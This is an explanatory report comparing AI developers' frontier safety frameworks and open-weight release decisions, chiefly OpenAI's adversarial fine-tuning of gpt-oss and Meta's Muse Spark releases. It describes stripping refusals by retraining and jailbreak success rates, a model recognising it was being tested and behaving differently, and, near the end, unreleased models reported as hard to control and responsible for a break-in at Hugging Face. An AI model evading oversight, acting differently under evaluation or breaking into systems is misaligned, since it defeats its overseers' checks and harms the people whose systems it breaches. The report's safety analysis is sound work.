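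A model reaches High in biology, for example, if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI's staff record the test results in a capabilities report, which an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews before advising the leadership. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model, as well as security controls that meet a High standard. OpenAI describes that standard in general terms, such as layered defences, access management and audits, and gives no RAND level for it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. It has not yet specified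 which safeguards would be sufficient, so it would have to halt development until it had.

The High threshold is almost a ban on publishing weights, because OpenAI's main safeguards would no longer work after publication. The practical way to release a model openly is to show that it stays below High even after someone retrains it for harm, as OpenAI set out to do with gpt-oss. OpenAI also treats releasing an existing model's weights as a change that can require new reports, because an assessment of the hosted model may no longer apply.

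OpenAI may also lower its own requirements for a kind of capability if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability of that kind and no comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

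The last condition makes this clause narrower than Google's. OpenAI couldn't cite a free Chinese model to justify publishing an equally dangerous one without working safeguards, because its own model would then be no better protected than the Chinese one. OpenAI could more plausibly use the clause to relax safeguards on a hosted model.

### Meta's risk before and after safeguards

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* took effect in April 2026, the same month Meta launched Muse Spark, a closed model. The framework starts with the catastrophes Meta wants to prevent in three areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. For each catastrophe, Meta describes specific ways it could happen, called threat scenarios, and tests how much a model would contribute to them.

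Meta assesses a model twice. The first assessment estimates the risk before mitigation, usually using a version without safeguards. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk then use it to assign the model one of three thresholds, which determines how Meta must protect the weights and what it must do before deployment. Once the safeguards are in place, Meta assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to deploy.

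| Threshold | Pre-mitigation risk | Security for the weights | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Depends on how Meta plans to deploy it | Deploy |
| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Heightened access controls and protection from theft and tampering | Deploy only if tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
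| Critical | Continued development could itself contribute substantially, or deployment could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Heightened access controls, as far as feasible and "commercially practicable" | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable; deploy only once it is moderate or lower |

"Substantially contribute" means the model would be a material factor in the outcome, while "uniquely enable" means it would be the essential one. Meta doesn't tie any row to a RAND level. Oddly, the qualification about what is commercially practicable appears at Critical, where the danger is greatest, but not at High. Meta also acknowledges that tight enough limits on access would be "functionally incompatible with continued active development", since many staff need to work with the model.

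#### Why the same model can get two ratings

In April, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) promised the same standards for open, controlled and closed releases. A model's residual risk must always be moderate or lower, but the tests differ. For a closed model, Meta considers attackers who can only send it prompts. For an open-weight model, it also considers attackers who retrain it, and it does some training of its own on dangerous subjects to estimate the most the model could do.

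The cyber tests show how this works. Meta starts with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system. If the model's chance of solving a challenge within ten attempts stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. This is a sensitive test, because ten attempts give even an unreliable model a good chance. If a model solves a challenge 13% of the time on a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is:

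1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75

Meta provisionally rates a model high if it reaches 75% in any category, and holds back that form of deployment until the model has gone through more realistic tests. The rating stands only if the model can, for example, break into a corporate-scale network from start to finish without setting off standard defences, or exploit a critical flaw in popular software.

Meta rates the risk of each deployment plan separately, so the same model could be rated moderate as a hosted service and high as a free download. This differs from a rule of publishing models below a risk threshold and guarding those above it, because which side a model falls on depends on how Meta plans to release it. Meta's approach is arguably better because it takes retraining into account. Meta also counts the security around a closed model's weights among the reasons its risk is acceptable.

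The biological safeguards would be harder to carry over to an open release. Meta's example of an acceptable result is at least 80% refusals or safe answers on BioTIER, a test about information useful for biological weapons, and at least 40% under typical attempts to bypass the safeguards. Those rates offer little assurance about a published model if retraining can remove the refusals. Meta also filters training data, which may be harder to undo, although someone with the weights could try to train the model on the missing material.

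#### From "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations"

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, was closer to the simple principle. Its instruction was "Do not release" for High-risk models and "Stop" for Critical ones. In April 2026 Meta changed these to "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". It also lowered the bar for both levels. A model once had to uniquely enable a threat scenario, but now, in most cases, it only has to contribute substantially to one. More models should therefore be rated High or Critical, but those ratings no longer rule out a release.

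Under its own rules, Meta could now publish a model with high pre-mitigation risk if the model's safeguards survived retraining. The heightened access controls would then have to end on release day, and Meta does not explain how it would reconcile those controls with a release. This case may never come up with today's safeguards.

Meta must also promptly update a model's published safety report when circumstances change its risk assessment, such as "transitioning from a closed deployment to an open release". This duty covers the report, not the release decision, but it means Meta cannot rely on a closed model's report when it later publishes the weights. Google's listed triggers for reassessing a released model are increases in ability, so publishing unchanged weights would not meet any of them.

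By October, Meta had a successor document, the Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and applied it to Muse Spark Open. Meta wrote that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release" and promised a full evaluation report soon. Meta evidently still ties releases to thresholds, but it did not state them in the announcement, so readers cannot tell from it whether they are stricter or looser than in April.

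### Other developers' models, and models below the threshold

Existing open-weight models mostly do not change these thresholds. Google measures the additional harm from misuse relative to a world without generative AI. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021. In its main cyber scenarios, Meta asks whether an attack becomes much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI. A new model can therefore cross a threshold, and its developer would have to treat it as dangerous, even if a Chinese open-weight model crossed the same threshold a year earlier.

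Google and OpenAI then use separate clauses to bring other developers' models back into consideration. Meta is less explicit. It tests a "reference class" of comparable models and reports the results, and it defines uplift studies as experiments in which the control group may use "textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". If the control group used a good free model, a new model would show less uplift. The comparison with public models could therefore affect Meta's risk rating itself, without Meta having to announce that it had relaxed a requirement.

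Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the version METR lists, had a similar clause. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because its model would add little risk, but it would then publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The policy set tiers of security based on what a model could do. Less capable models needed protection from opportunistic attackers, and those above the next threshold needed protection from most attackers, though not from states or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic publishes no comparable weights, so it has only had to apply the part of the principle that concerns guarding models.

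The thresholds also cannot explain why companies guard models below them. Google DeepMind (2025) applies security as part of normal development, before a model reaches a critical level. Meta applies baseline weight security to every frontier model it releases under its framework, and the protection for a model rated moderate or lower depends on "the deployment strategy". Meta could therefore publish the weights of one moderate model and guard those of another that is equally capable.

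That would not break any of the rules, which allow a company to publish a safe model but don't require it to. Some protection below the threshold also makes sense when tests can miss abilities, or when a model is still in training and may soon cross the threshold. But if a company has finished testing a model and found it safe to publish, it can't cite catastrophic misuse as its reason for keeping the weights secret, and the reason is more likely to be commercial.

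## How did OpenAI test whether gpt-oss was safe to publish?

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the model to be harmful and checked whether it would stay below the High threshold. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments, which remain the most fully documented attempt to show that a developer can release one model's weights while guarding those of stronger models. OpenAI was testing its own product, though it asked outsiders to review the method.

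### Playing the attacker

Wallace and colleagues used adversarial fine-tuning, training gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields and then measuring what it could do. Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Gemma and Llama 3, had estimated possible harm from how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the published version, which a determined attacker would change.

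OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is generous, because OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4.2 million to $8.4 million at cloud prices, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. An attacker with that much to spend on retraining would mainly lack the expertise to train a model from scratch.

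During training, OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% with little loss of general ability. It then trained one copy further in biology, with access to the web, and another in hacking. It used the same in-house methods as for its own reasoning models and kept both copies private.

With refusals so easy to remove, OpenAI's case for publishing gpt-oss depended on the model lacking dangerous abilities.

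OpenAI did not try to tune gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the third kind of capability in its framework, because it considered the model far from the High threshold and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that o3 and o4-mini did better than gpt-oss on software engineering and AI research tasks.

### The biology results

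Wallace and colleagues compared the tuned model with a version of o3 that also had its refusals removed and could search the web, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). The table shows, in percentages, the models' scores from Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an online summary of the study, and OpenAI's figures for human experts.

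| Test | gpt-oss before tuning | gpt-oss after tuning | o3 | Best other open model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge: facts that people usually learn only by working in the field | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 80 |
| Long-form questions about biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen3) | About 20 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published lab procedures | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 54 |
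| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 36.4 |

The tuned model and o3 scored about the same on the first two tests. Wallace and colleagues write that the tuned model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, but the scores show o3 ahead by 1.2 points. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) also puts o3 ahead by 1.2 points, and OpenAI's model card ranks o3 first. Some of the tests have margins of error of several points, so either result is effectively a tie.

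The tuned model clearly trailed o3 only in debugging lab procedures, by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench. It trailed the human experts by even more, although OpenAI had added training data aimed at this weakness. The final round of biology training raised none of the four scores by more than five points above the model's scores with refusals removed and web access added.

OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the tuned model and o3 scored about the same on average. According to Papernotes, the tuned model scored higher on knowledge of pathogens (53.6% to 49.0%) and lower on questions that only a few specialists could answer (47.9% to 54.8%). SecureBio judged that the tuned model was still below o3 in overall reliability and depth. "Below o3" is a fair summary of the evidence as a whole, although it was not true on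 every test.

### The hacking results

OpenAI tested cybersecurity skills with capture-the-flag challenges, like those in Meta's tests, and five simulated networks. On the professional-level challenges, the tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. It scored slightly above ordinary gpt-oss, but the difference was small enough to be chance. On the networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack unaided.

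The challenge scores count a success if the model finds the answer within 12 attempts, and a real attacker could try more often. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect with this formula:

share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for repeated attempts failing for the same reason. α would be 1 if attempts were independent, and a lower value means that each further attempt helps less. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. Well-funded attackers could make that many attempts when looking for flaws in public code on their own machines, but hundreds of failures against a live system would probably expose them.

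Extra training helped so little partly because ordinary gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so OpenAI had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came mainly from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, rather than from gaps in hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in such general skills, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that specialised training added little. They also tried several other ways to draw out more ability, and none gained more than four points.

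### An absolute test and a marginal test

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded from these results that even the tuned gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The comparison with o3 supported this, because OpenAI had already judged o3 below High. OpenAI also concluded that publishing gpt-oss was unlikely to significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

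The first conclusion comes from an absolute test, which compares a model with a fixed level of danger. The second comes from a marginal test, which compares it with models people can already download. A model can pass one test and fail the other. If gpt-oss had been well below High but far better at biology than any model already available for download, it would have passed the absolute test and failed the marginal one. A model above High would fail the absolute test but pass the marginal one if people could already download an equally dangerous model.

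The result of a marginal test also depends on when it is run. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with the tuned gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished a month or two earlier, the same weights would have looked more like an advance, though they would have been no more dangerous in themselves.

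The comparison also made gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was, because OpenAI tuned its own model and gave it web access but did neither for the three Chinese models. Papernotes also gives scores for a closer match, a version of gpt-oss with its refusals removed and no web access. That version trails the best Chinese model on three of the four biology tests and leads by about five points on TroubleshootingBench.

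However, test scores don't measure everything that matters to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a model might add risk by being easier to run or retrain. gpt-oss-120b fits on one data-centre chip, while Kimi K2 is much larger, with about a trillion parameters. thezvi points out that OpenAI made a smaller, cheaper and more effective model and released it because the improvement was too small to count, and that other developers can then do the same.

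Suppose every developer considers it harmless to beat the best free model by three points on some dangerous skill. Ten releases in a row could then raise the best free model by 30 points, with each one passing the marginal test. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could push open-weight models to High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements". Stopping this process would require an absolute limit, so the marginal finding could support OpenAI's decision but could not safely replace the finding about High.

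thezvi thought that using both tests on the tuned model was the right rule, provided that a bad answer to either would have stopped the release. OpenAI's framework makes the High threshold binding. The company describes the marginal question as one it "chose to investigate", and has not published a score at which it would have withheld the model.

### What the reviewers questioned

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

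METR contributed 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI would consider only those it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The early draft METR saw gave preliminary results for a tuned version of o4-mini, because OpenAI ran the full experiments on gpt-oss after hearing from the reviewers. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval for what METR published. METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to the confidential draft, and says its conclusions did not change.

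Several of METR's points concerned ProtocolQA. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except this one. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had scored the models too high. OpenAI fixed it and reran the models, added training data on debugging procedures, and created TroubleshootingBench from procedures that experts had used but never put online. These changes made the finding more convincing, because the lab-debugging tests are the ones on which the tuned model clearly falls short.

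OpenAI turned down three of the urgent recommendations:

- It declined to rerun every test with software that picks the best of several attempts, because it had tried this on some tests and expected little more from the rest.
- It kept ProtocolQA among the tests that count towards the threshold, although a reviewer thought it covered real lab work too poorly. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same safety signal.
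- It did not calculate how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give, because closed models refused too few of the test questions for this to be informative.

METR's main remaining objection was that OpenAI had not said what score would count as High. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement, and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR counted five of its six urgent points as implemented and this one as only partly addressed.

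The missing threshold matters because the verdict can depend on which expert baseline is used. On tacit knowledge, the tuned model scored 75.7%. That is above the 80th percentile of individual experts (63%) but below the score experts get as a group when their most common answer is used (80%). Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they cannot check how far either model was from High. The margin for o3 was not large. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold, and less than three weeks before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology.

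thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests and thought the release made the world safer on balance. But Greenblatt also saw about a 25% chance that people would later decide the model had been High capability all along. thezvi himself considered the release a huge mistake because he expected Chinese developers to learn from the model's visible reasoning and OpenAI's training techniques, which would shrink the American lead even if nobody used gpt-oss to cause harm. OpenAI's tests did not cover this effect.

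### How the findings have aged

The finding that gpt-oss added only marginal risk has held up well, mostly because other developers have since released much stronger open-weight models for free. Someone looking for help with an attack in December 2026 would have little reason to start with gpt-oss.

The absolute finding is harder to judge because no public study appears to have repeated the adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss with newer methods to see whether the model can now reach High. Wallace and colleagues listed several reasons they might have underestimated the model, including limited training data and the basic software they gave it for using tools. Better software could help with some of the failures they saw in the hacking tests, such as losing track of time or dropping a good approach. Anyone can add such software to the weights, which were published in 2025.

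The review also covered only some kinds of attacker. METR notes that it left out anyone with more resources, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and publishes the result. Others could then build on those weights without paying for the retraining. OpenAI did find one reason to doubt that adding biology data would help quickly. It had cut some biology data from gpt-oss's original training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such cut. That also means the cut provided little measurable protection.

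Newer research makes "below o3" a somewhat less reassuring result than it seemed in 2025. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices answered biosecurity questions with the help of several leading models, including o3. They were about four times as accurate as novices who had only ordinary internet search. OpenAI's High threshold in biology also concerns help for novices. The trial does not show that o3 alone would reach that threshold, because the participants used other models too, and answering questions is much easier than making a weapon.

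OpenAI does not appear to have repeated the test for a newer open-weight model, and it has had little occasion to. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* reported that the later gpt-oss-safeguard models are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. The original test arguably covers them, since an attacker able to retrain gpt-oss could have made similar changes. OpenAI has not always applied this standard to its closed models either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by thezvi, says the company once committed to testing all its frontier models this rigorously, failed to do so and then quietly dropped the commitment.

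The same test would be much harder to pass with a model close to OpenAI's current best. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues had expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level. They thought developers would then need new ways to keep releases safe, such as making models resist harmful retraining, and better public defences against biological and cyber attacks.

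## Why did Meta keep Muse Spark closed in April 2026 and publish a version in October?

OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding that even a copy retrained for harmful use stayed below its High threshold. Meta could not argue this about Muse Spark, because its own tests in April 2026 put the model in the high-risk category for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta kept those weights closed. In October it published the weights of a later version, although the Muse Spark line had become more capable by then. Meta has explained this release much less well than its decision to keep the April weights closed.

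### A warning, then a closed launch

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in an open letter called *Personal Superintelligence* that very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. The letter named no model and set no threshold, but it was a change of tone for a company that had been publishing its best language models since 2023.

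Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model on April 8, 2026. Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta therefore had not given up on open releases when it withheld this model.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later told Bloomberg that Meta kept Muse Spark closed because it had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", especially biological risk, as quoted in Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. Wang knows the decision at first hand, because under Meta's rules the chief AI officer is one of the two executives who set a model's risk rating. His explanation is consistent with the safety report that Meta published on April 28, almost three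 weeks after the launch.

### What Meta's tests found in April

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated only chemical and biological weapons as high risk before safeguards, because Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to an attack if deployed without them. It rated cybersecurity and loss of control as moderate risk or lower, mainly because Muse Spark lacked the necessary abilities.

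Part of the evidence on weapons came from tests of ordinary laboratory science. Meta was concerned that Muse Spark substantially outperformed human experts on biological knowledge and on troubleshooting lab work. gpt-oss had looked reasonably safe to publish because it was weak at troubleshooting.

Meta also tested the steps that make a real attack difficult, which it calls bottlenecks. Because closed models often refuse such questions, it compared Muse Spark with three open models, which it did not name:

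| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Best open model | Other two open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring, producing and delivering chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 and 0.0 |
| Acquiring, producing and delivering biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 and 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 and 33.0 |

One open model had thus already matched or beaten Muse Spark on two of the three tests, and Meta still rated Muse Spark high.

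The April assessment also left out the most sophisticated attackers. Meta distinguishes three outcomes: people with limited skills obtaining low- or medium-impact weapons, experts obtaining known high-impact weapons, and experts developing entirely new biological weapons. It concentrated on the first two because the model was available only in Meta's own products, without a programming interface (API). Meta thought Muse Spark might pose similar risks for new weapons, but postponed a full assessment until a future deployment called for one. Publishing the weights would seem to call for one, since well-resourced groups of experts are the attackers most able to run and retrain a large model.

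The cyber results were weaker. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark on the first attempt, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. It completed none of the multi-step attacks in another test, CyScenarioBench. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, similarly found that the model could scout a target and sometimes break in, but could not reliably combine such steps into a full operation.

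These results are reliable only if the model was showing its real abilities. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, and none of those 3 concerned dangerous capabilities.

### Which safeguards travel with the weights

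Meta reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower with several layers of protection. The model and the systems around it refuse requests about chemical and biological weapons. Other systems detect and deter people who keep trying, and look for worrying patterns in a user's activity over time. Meta did not publish the full list of protections because it thought doing so would weaken them.

Some of these safeguards are built into the weights, and others are part of Meta's service. When Meta filters dangerous material out of the training data or trains the model to refuse, it changes the weights, so a downloaded copy has the same protection until somebody alters it. A filter that checks requests runs on Meta's computers, so a person who downloads the model can use it without the filter.

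| Safeguard | Where it works | What happens when Meta publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of training data | Weights | It travels, but an attacker can try to teach the model the missing material |
| Training the model to refuse | Weights | It travels, but further training can remove it |
| System prompts, filters and other guardrails | Service | They stay behind; each host decides whether to add its own |
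| Deterring persistent misuse and monitoring users over time | Service | They stay behind; Meta cannot see what people do on their own machines |
| Limiting tools and outside access | Service | The limits end; users can connect whatever tools they like |
| Fixing newly found weaknesses | Service | Meta can offer a new version but cannot update existing copies |

Muse Spark refused or safely answered 98% of the prompts in BioTIER, a biological weapons test. But Meta ran its refusal tests on the deployed system, with the service's safeguards in place, so the result doesn't show how often a downloaded copy would refuse.

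Meta reported that attempts to talk the model into helping with cyber misuse succeeded 9.0% of the time when it was tested alone and 8.2% when it was tested as part of Meta AI, the assistant built on it, so most of the measured resistance was in the weights. The service's guardrails added little on this test and made the assistant refuse many more harmless cyber questions (30.3% in its Instant mode, compared with 11.0% for the model alone). However, a test made up of prompts gives little indication of what months of account monitoring would catch. Outside testers also found a few ways around the safeguards, most of which Meta fixed in Meta AI before the launch.

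Meta deliberately did not retrain the model to be harmful in any of these tests, writing that "we assume a threat model of a user without access to model weights". It did test a "helpful-only" version that had never learned to refuse. That test gives some idea of what an attacker would have after removing the refusals, but not of what the attacker could achieve by then training the model on weapons research.

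The April risk rating therefore depended partly on Meta keeping the weights secret. Meta says it keeps a central inventory of weights and gives each saved version of a model a sensitivity score, with stricter controls for higher scores. It also says it limits who can read or change the weights, monitors for theft and tampering, and studies likely attackers. It doesn't say which attackers these measures are meant to stop or give a RAND security level for them.

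### A more capable model in July

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on July 9, still with closed weights. Outside developers could now use the model through an API, write their own instructions for it and connect it to their own software.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) found that chemical and biological risk was still high before safeguards and that Meta could no longer rule out high cybersecurity risk. The table compares the two versions using figures from the July report, some of which differ from Meta's April figures.

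| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench: hacking challenges solved on the first attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-step attacks | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Software tasks in biological design, average score | 39.2 | 55.2 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | 54.1 | 63.2 |
| StrongREJECT v2: successful attempts to get forbidden answers | 25.2% | 0.5% |

Meta's cyber rating was again cautious, since Muse Spark 1.1 still failed almost every long attack. In biology, Meta found that the model was more capable but posed no new kind of risk. It kept the high rating for the same two outcomes as in April and did not extend it to new biological weapons.

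The last row is the best public evidence that Meta's safeguards improved. Meta tested the model without the service's guardrails for those figures, so the improvement came from the weights and would remain in any downloaded copy. The model became much harder to fool with prompts, but Meta reported no measurement of its resistance to retraining, which is a separate property.

Meta again reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower, this time with safeguards tailored to the API. It advised developers to add their own protections, such as strict lists of permitted tools. On weight security, Meta wrote only that it still used the measures it had described in April.

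### From Muse Glimmer to Muse Spark Open

Meta's first open-weight Muse model was the small Muse Glimmer, released in August. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) describes Glimmer as derived from Muse Spark. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of the model's documentation on Hugging Face, Meta rated Glimmer's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Glimmer therefore raises few of the questions that Muse Spark does.

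The hosts of the podcast *This Week in Startups* reported that on the day of the Glimmer release Meta was also planning an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. They added that Zuckerberg had proposed independent boards to review the criteria for model safety. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would publish the weights.

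Meta released Muse Wonder, its strongest model, on October 12. It did not say at first whether it would publish the model's weights, as Constantin noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*. Three days later, Meta published Muse Spark Open and kept Wonder closed.

Meta based its safety case for releasing Muse Spark Open on the additional safety training and on the model meeting the thresholds in the Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta also reported strong safeguards in every risk category it measured. The announcement does not give the model's risk rating before safeguards, although the April and July reports both included such a rating.

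That rating matters because safety training is a safeguard. It can make a model refuse more often, but it doesn't change what the model can do once someone removes the refusals. The July report rated Muse Spark 1.1 as high risk in biology, and possibly in cybersecurity, before safeguards. Version 1.2, the basis for the open model, came later and was unlikely to be much less capable. If Meta still used the April definitions in October, the safeguards in the weights had to lower a high-risk model to moderate risk without any safeguards in the service.

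That would be an important result, because retraining usually removes refusals cheaply. Meta promised in April to consider attackers who retrain an open model, so it may well have tested for this, but its October announcement doesn't mention such a test. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, published scores for a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss retrained to be harmful.

Meta refers readers to the model card, the documentation published with the weights on Hugging Face, for detailed results. As of early December 2026, seven weeks after the release, Meta does not appear to have published the full evaluation report it promised. Meta took almost three weeks to publish its report on the first Muse Spark, but people could not download that model in the meantime.

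Retraining Muse Spark Open is also a normal use of the model. PyTorch announced tools for fine-tuning on examples and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Meta recommends these tools to developers who want to customise the model. Most will use them for harmless work, but the same methods can remove the model's refusals.

### Why Muse Wonder stayed closed

According to Kitson's summary, Wang told Bloomberg that Meta generally doesn't open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. "Security" could mean preventing misuse, protecting the weights, or both. "Performance" is harder to understand as a safety reason, unless a better model is also more dangerous. It makes more sense as a commercial reason, because the best model is the one customers will pay for and competitors would most like to copy.

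Withholding the most advanced model also differs from applying a risk threshold, because a model can become eligible for release just because Meta has built a better one. When Meta launched Muse Wonder, Muse Spark 1.2 stopped being its best model without becoming any less dangerous.

### How well the possible explanations fit

Better safeguards are the explanation closest to Meta's own. Successful attacks fell sharply between the first two versions, and Meta gave the open version more safety training. But the published improvement covers only attacks made through prompts, and anyone with the weights can also retrain the model. Without results for a retrained model, outsiders can't tell whether Meta solved the problem that had kept Muse Spark closed or decided to tolerate it.

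Meta may also have released Muse Spark Open because similar models were available elsewhere. By October people could already download stronger Chinese models, so Muse Spark Open probably gave attackers little that they lacked. This is a good argument that the release did limited harm, but it explains Meta's change of mind less well. The bottleneck tests had already shown in April that one open model was roughly as capable as Muse Spark at two of the three kinds of task, and Meta kept Muse Spark closed anyway. Muse Spark still did better on the chemical tests in April, and a larger choice of free models may have changed Meta's view by October, but Meta did not give this reason in its announcement.

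Commercial strategy best explains the timing. Zuckerberg promised open Muse models on the day Meta launched the first closed one. About two months before Meta announced that version 1.2 met its safety thresholds, it was already planning to release the model openly. By the time it did, it had two newer closed models. Fortune (2026) notes that the Llama models had given Meta influence over the AI industry, while competitors earned more by selling access to closed models. By publishing an older model and selling access to the newest, Meta can try for both influence and revenue.

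The licences fit this explanation too. Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0 but put Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License, which limits commercial use but still lets many developers use the model for free. According to Kitson, Wang also wants the centre of open-source AI to stay in the United States and expects Chinese developers to use the model. In *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, Constantin sees a regulatory benefit to the open release, because the European Union's AI Act relaxes some duties for open-source models, but Kitson notes that models posing systemic risks don't get that relief.

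Commercial motives do not mean that the safety work was a pretence. Meta could have chosen a model to publish for business reasons and still refused to release it unless it passed safety tests. It also gave its least restrictive licence to Glimmer, a model with a moderate risk rating and less commercial value, which makes sense for both safety and business reasons. Most plausibly, Meta wanted to return to open releases, chose a model it no longer needed to keep exclusive, and judged the extra training sufficient. The best way to check that last judgement would be published results from a copy retrained for harmful use.

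## What does security protect beyond the capability already released?

In early December 2026, anyone with enough hardware could run Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, for free. A thief inside a leading developer's network could take several things that this download doesn't include. Their value varies widely, and some of the most valuable are not weights.

### The lead of public models

The best closed models on sale are about three to six months ahead of the best open-weight models in general ability, and about four to seven months ahead in cyber skills. Someone who stole the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest publicly available model, would gain that lead over someone using Kimi, an open-weight model.

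Paying customers can already use Fable 5.2, and competitors can copy some of its ability through distillation, so a foreign company that wants good programming help has little need to steal the weights. Theft is most useful for purposes the developer would block, or for work the thief doesn't want the developer to see.

### Models the companies have not released

The lead is larger if it includes models that companies use only internally. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models "far more powerful" than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told Axios that the models had been difficult to contain or control in internal tests and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. An Anthropic mathematician had just used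 one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Unreleased models were also responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

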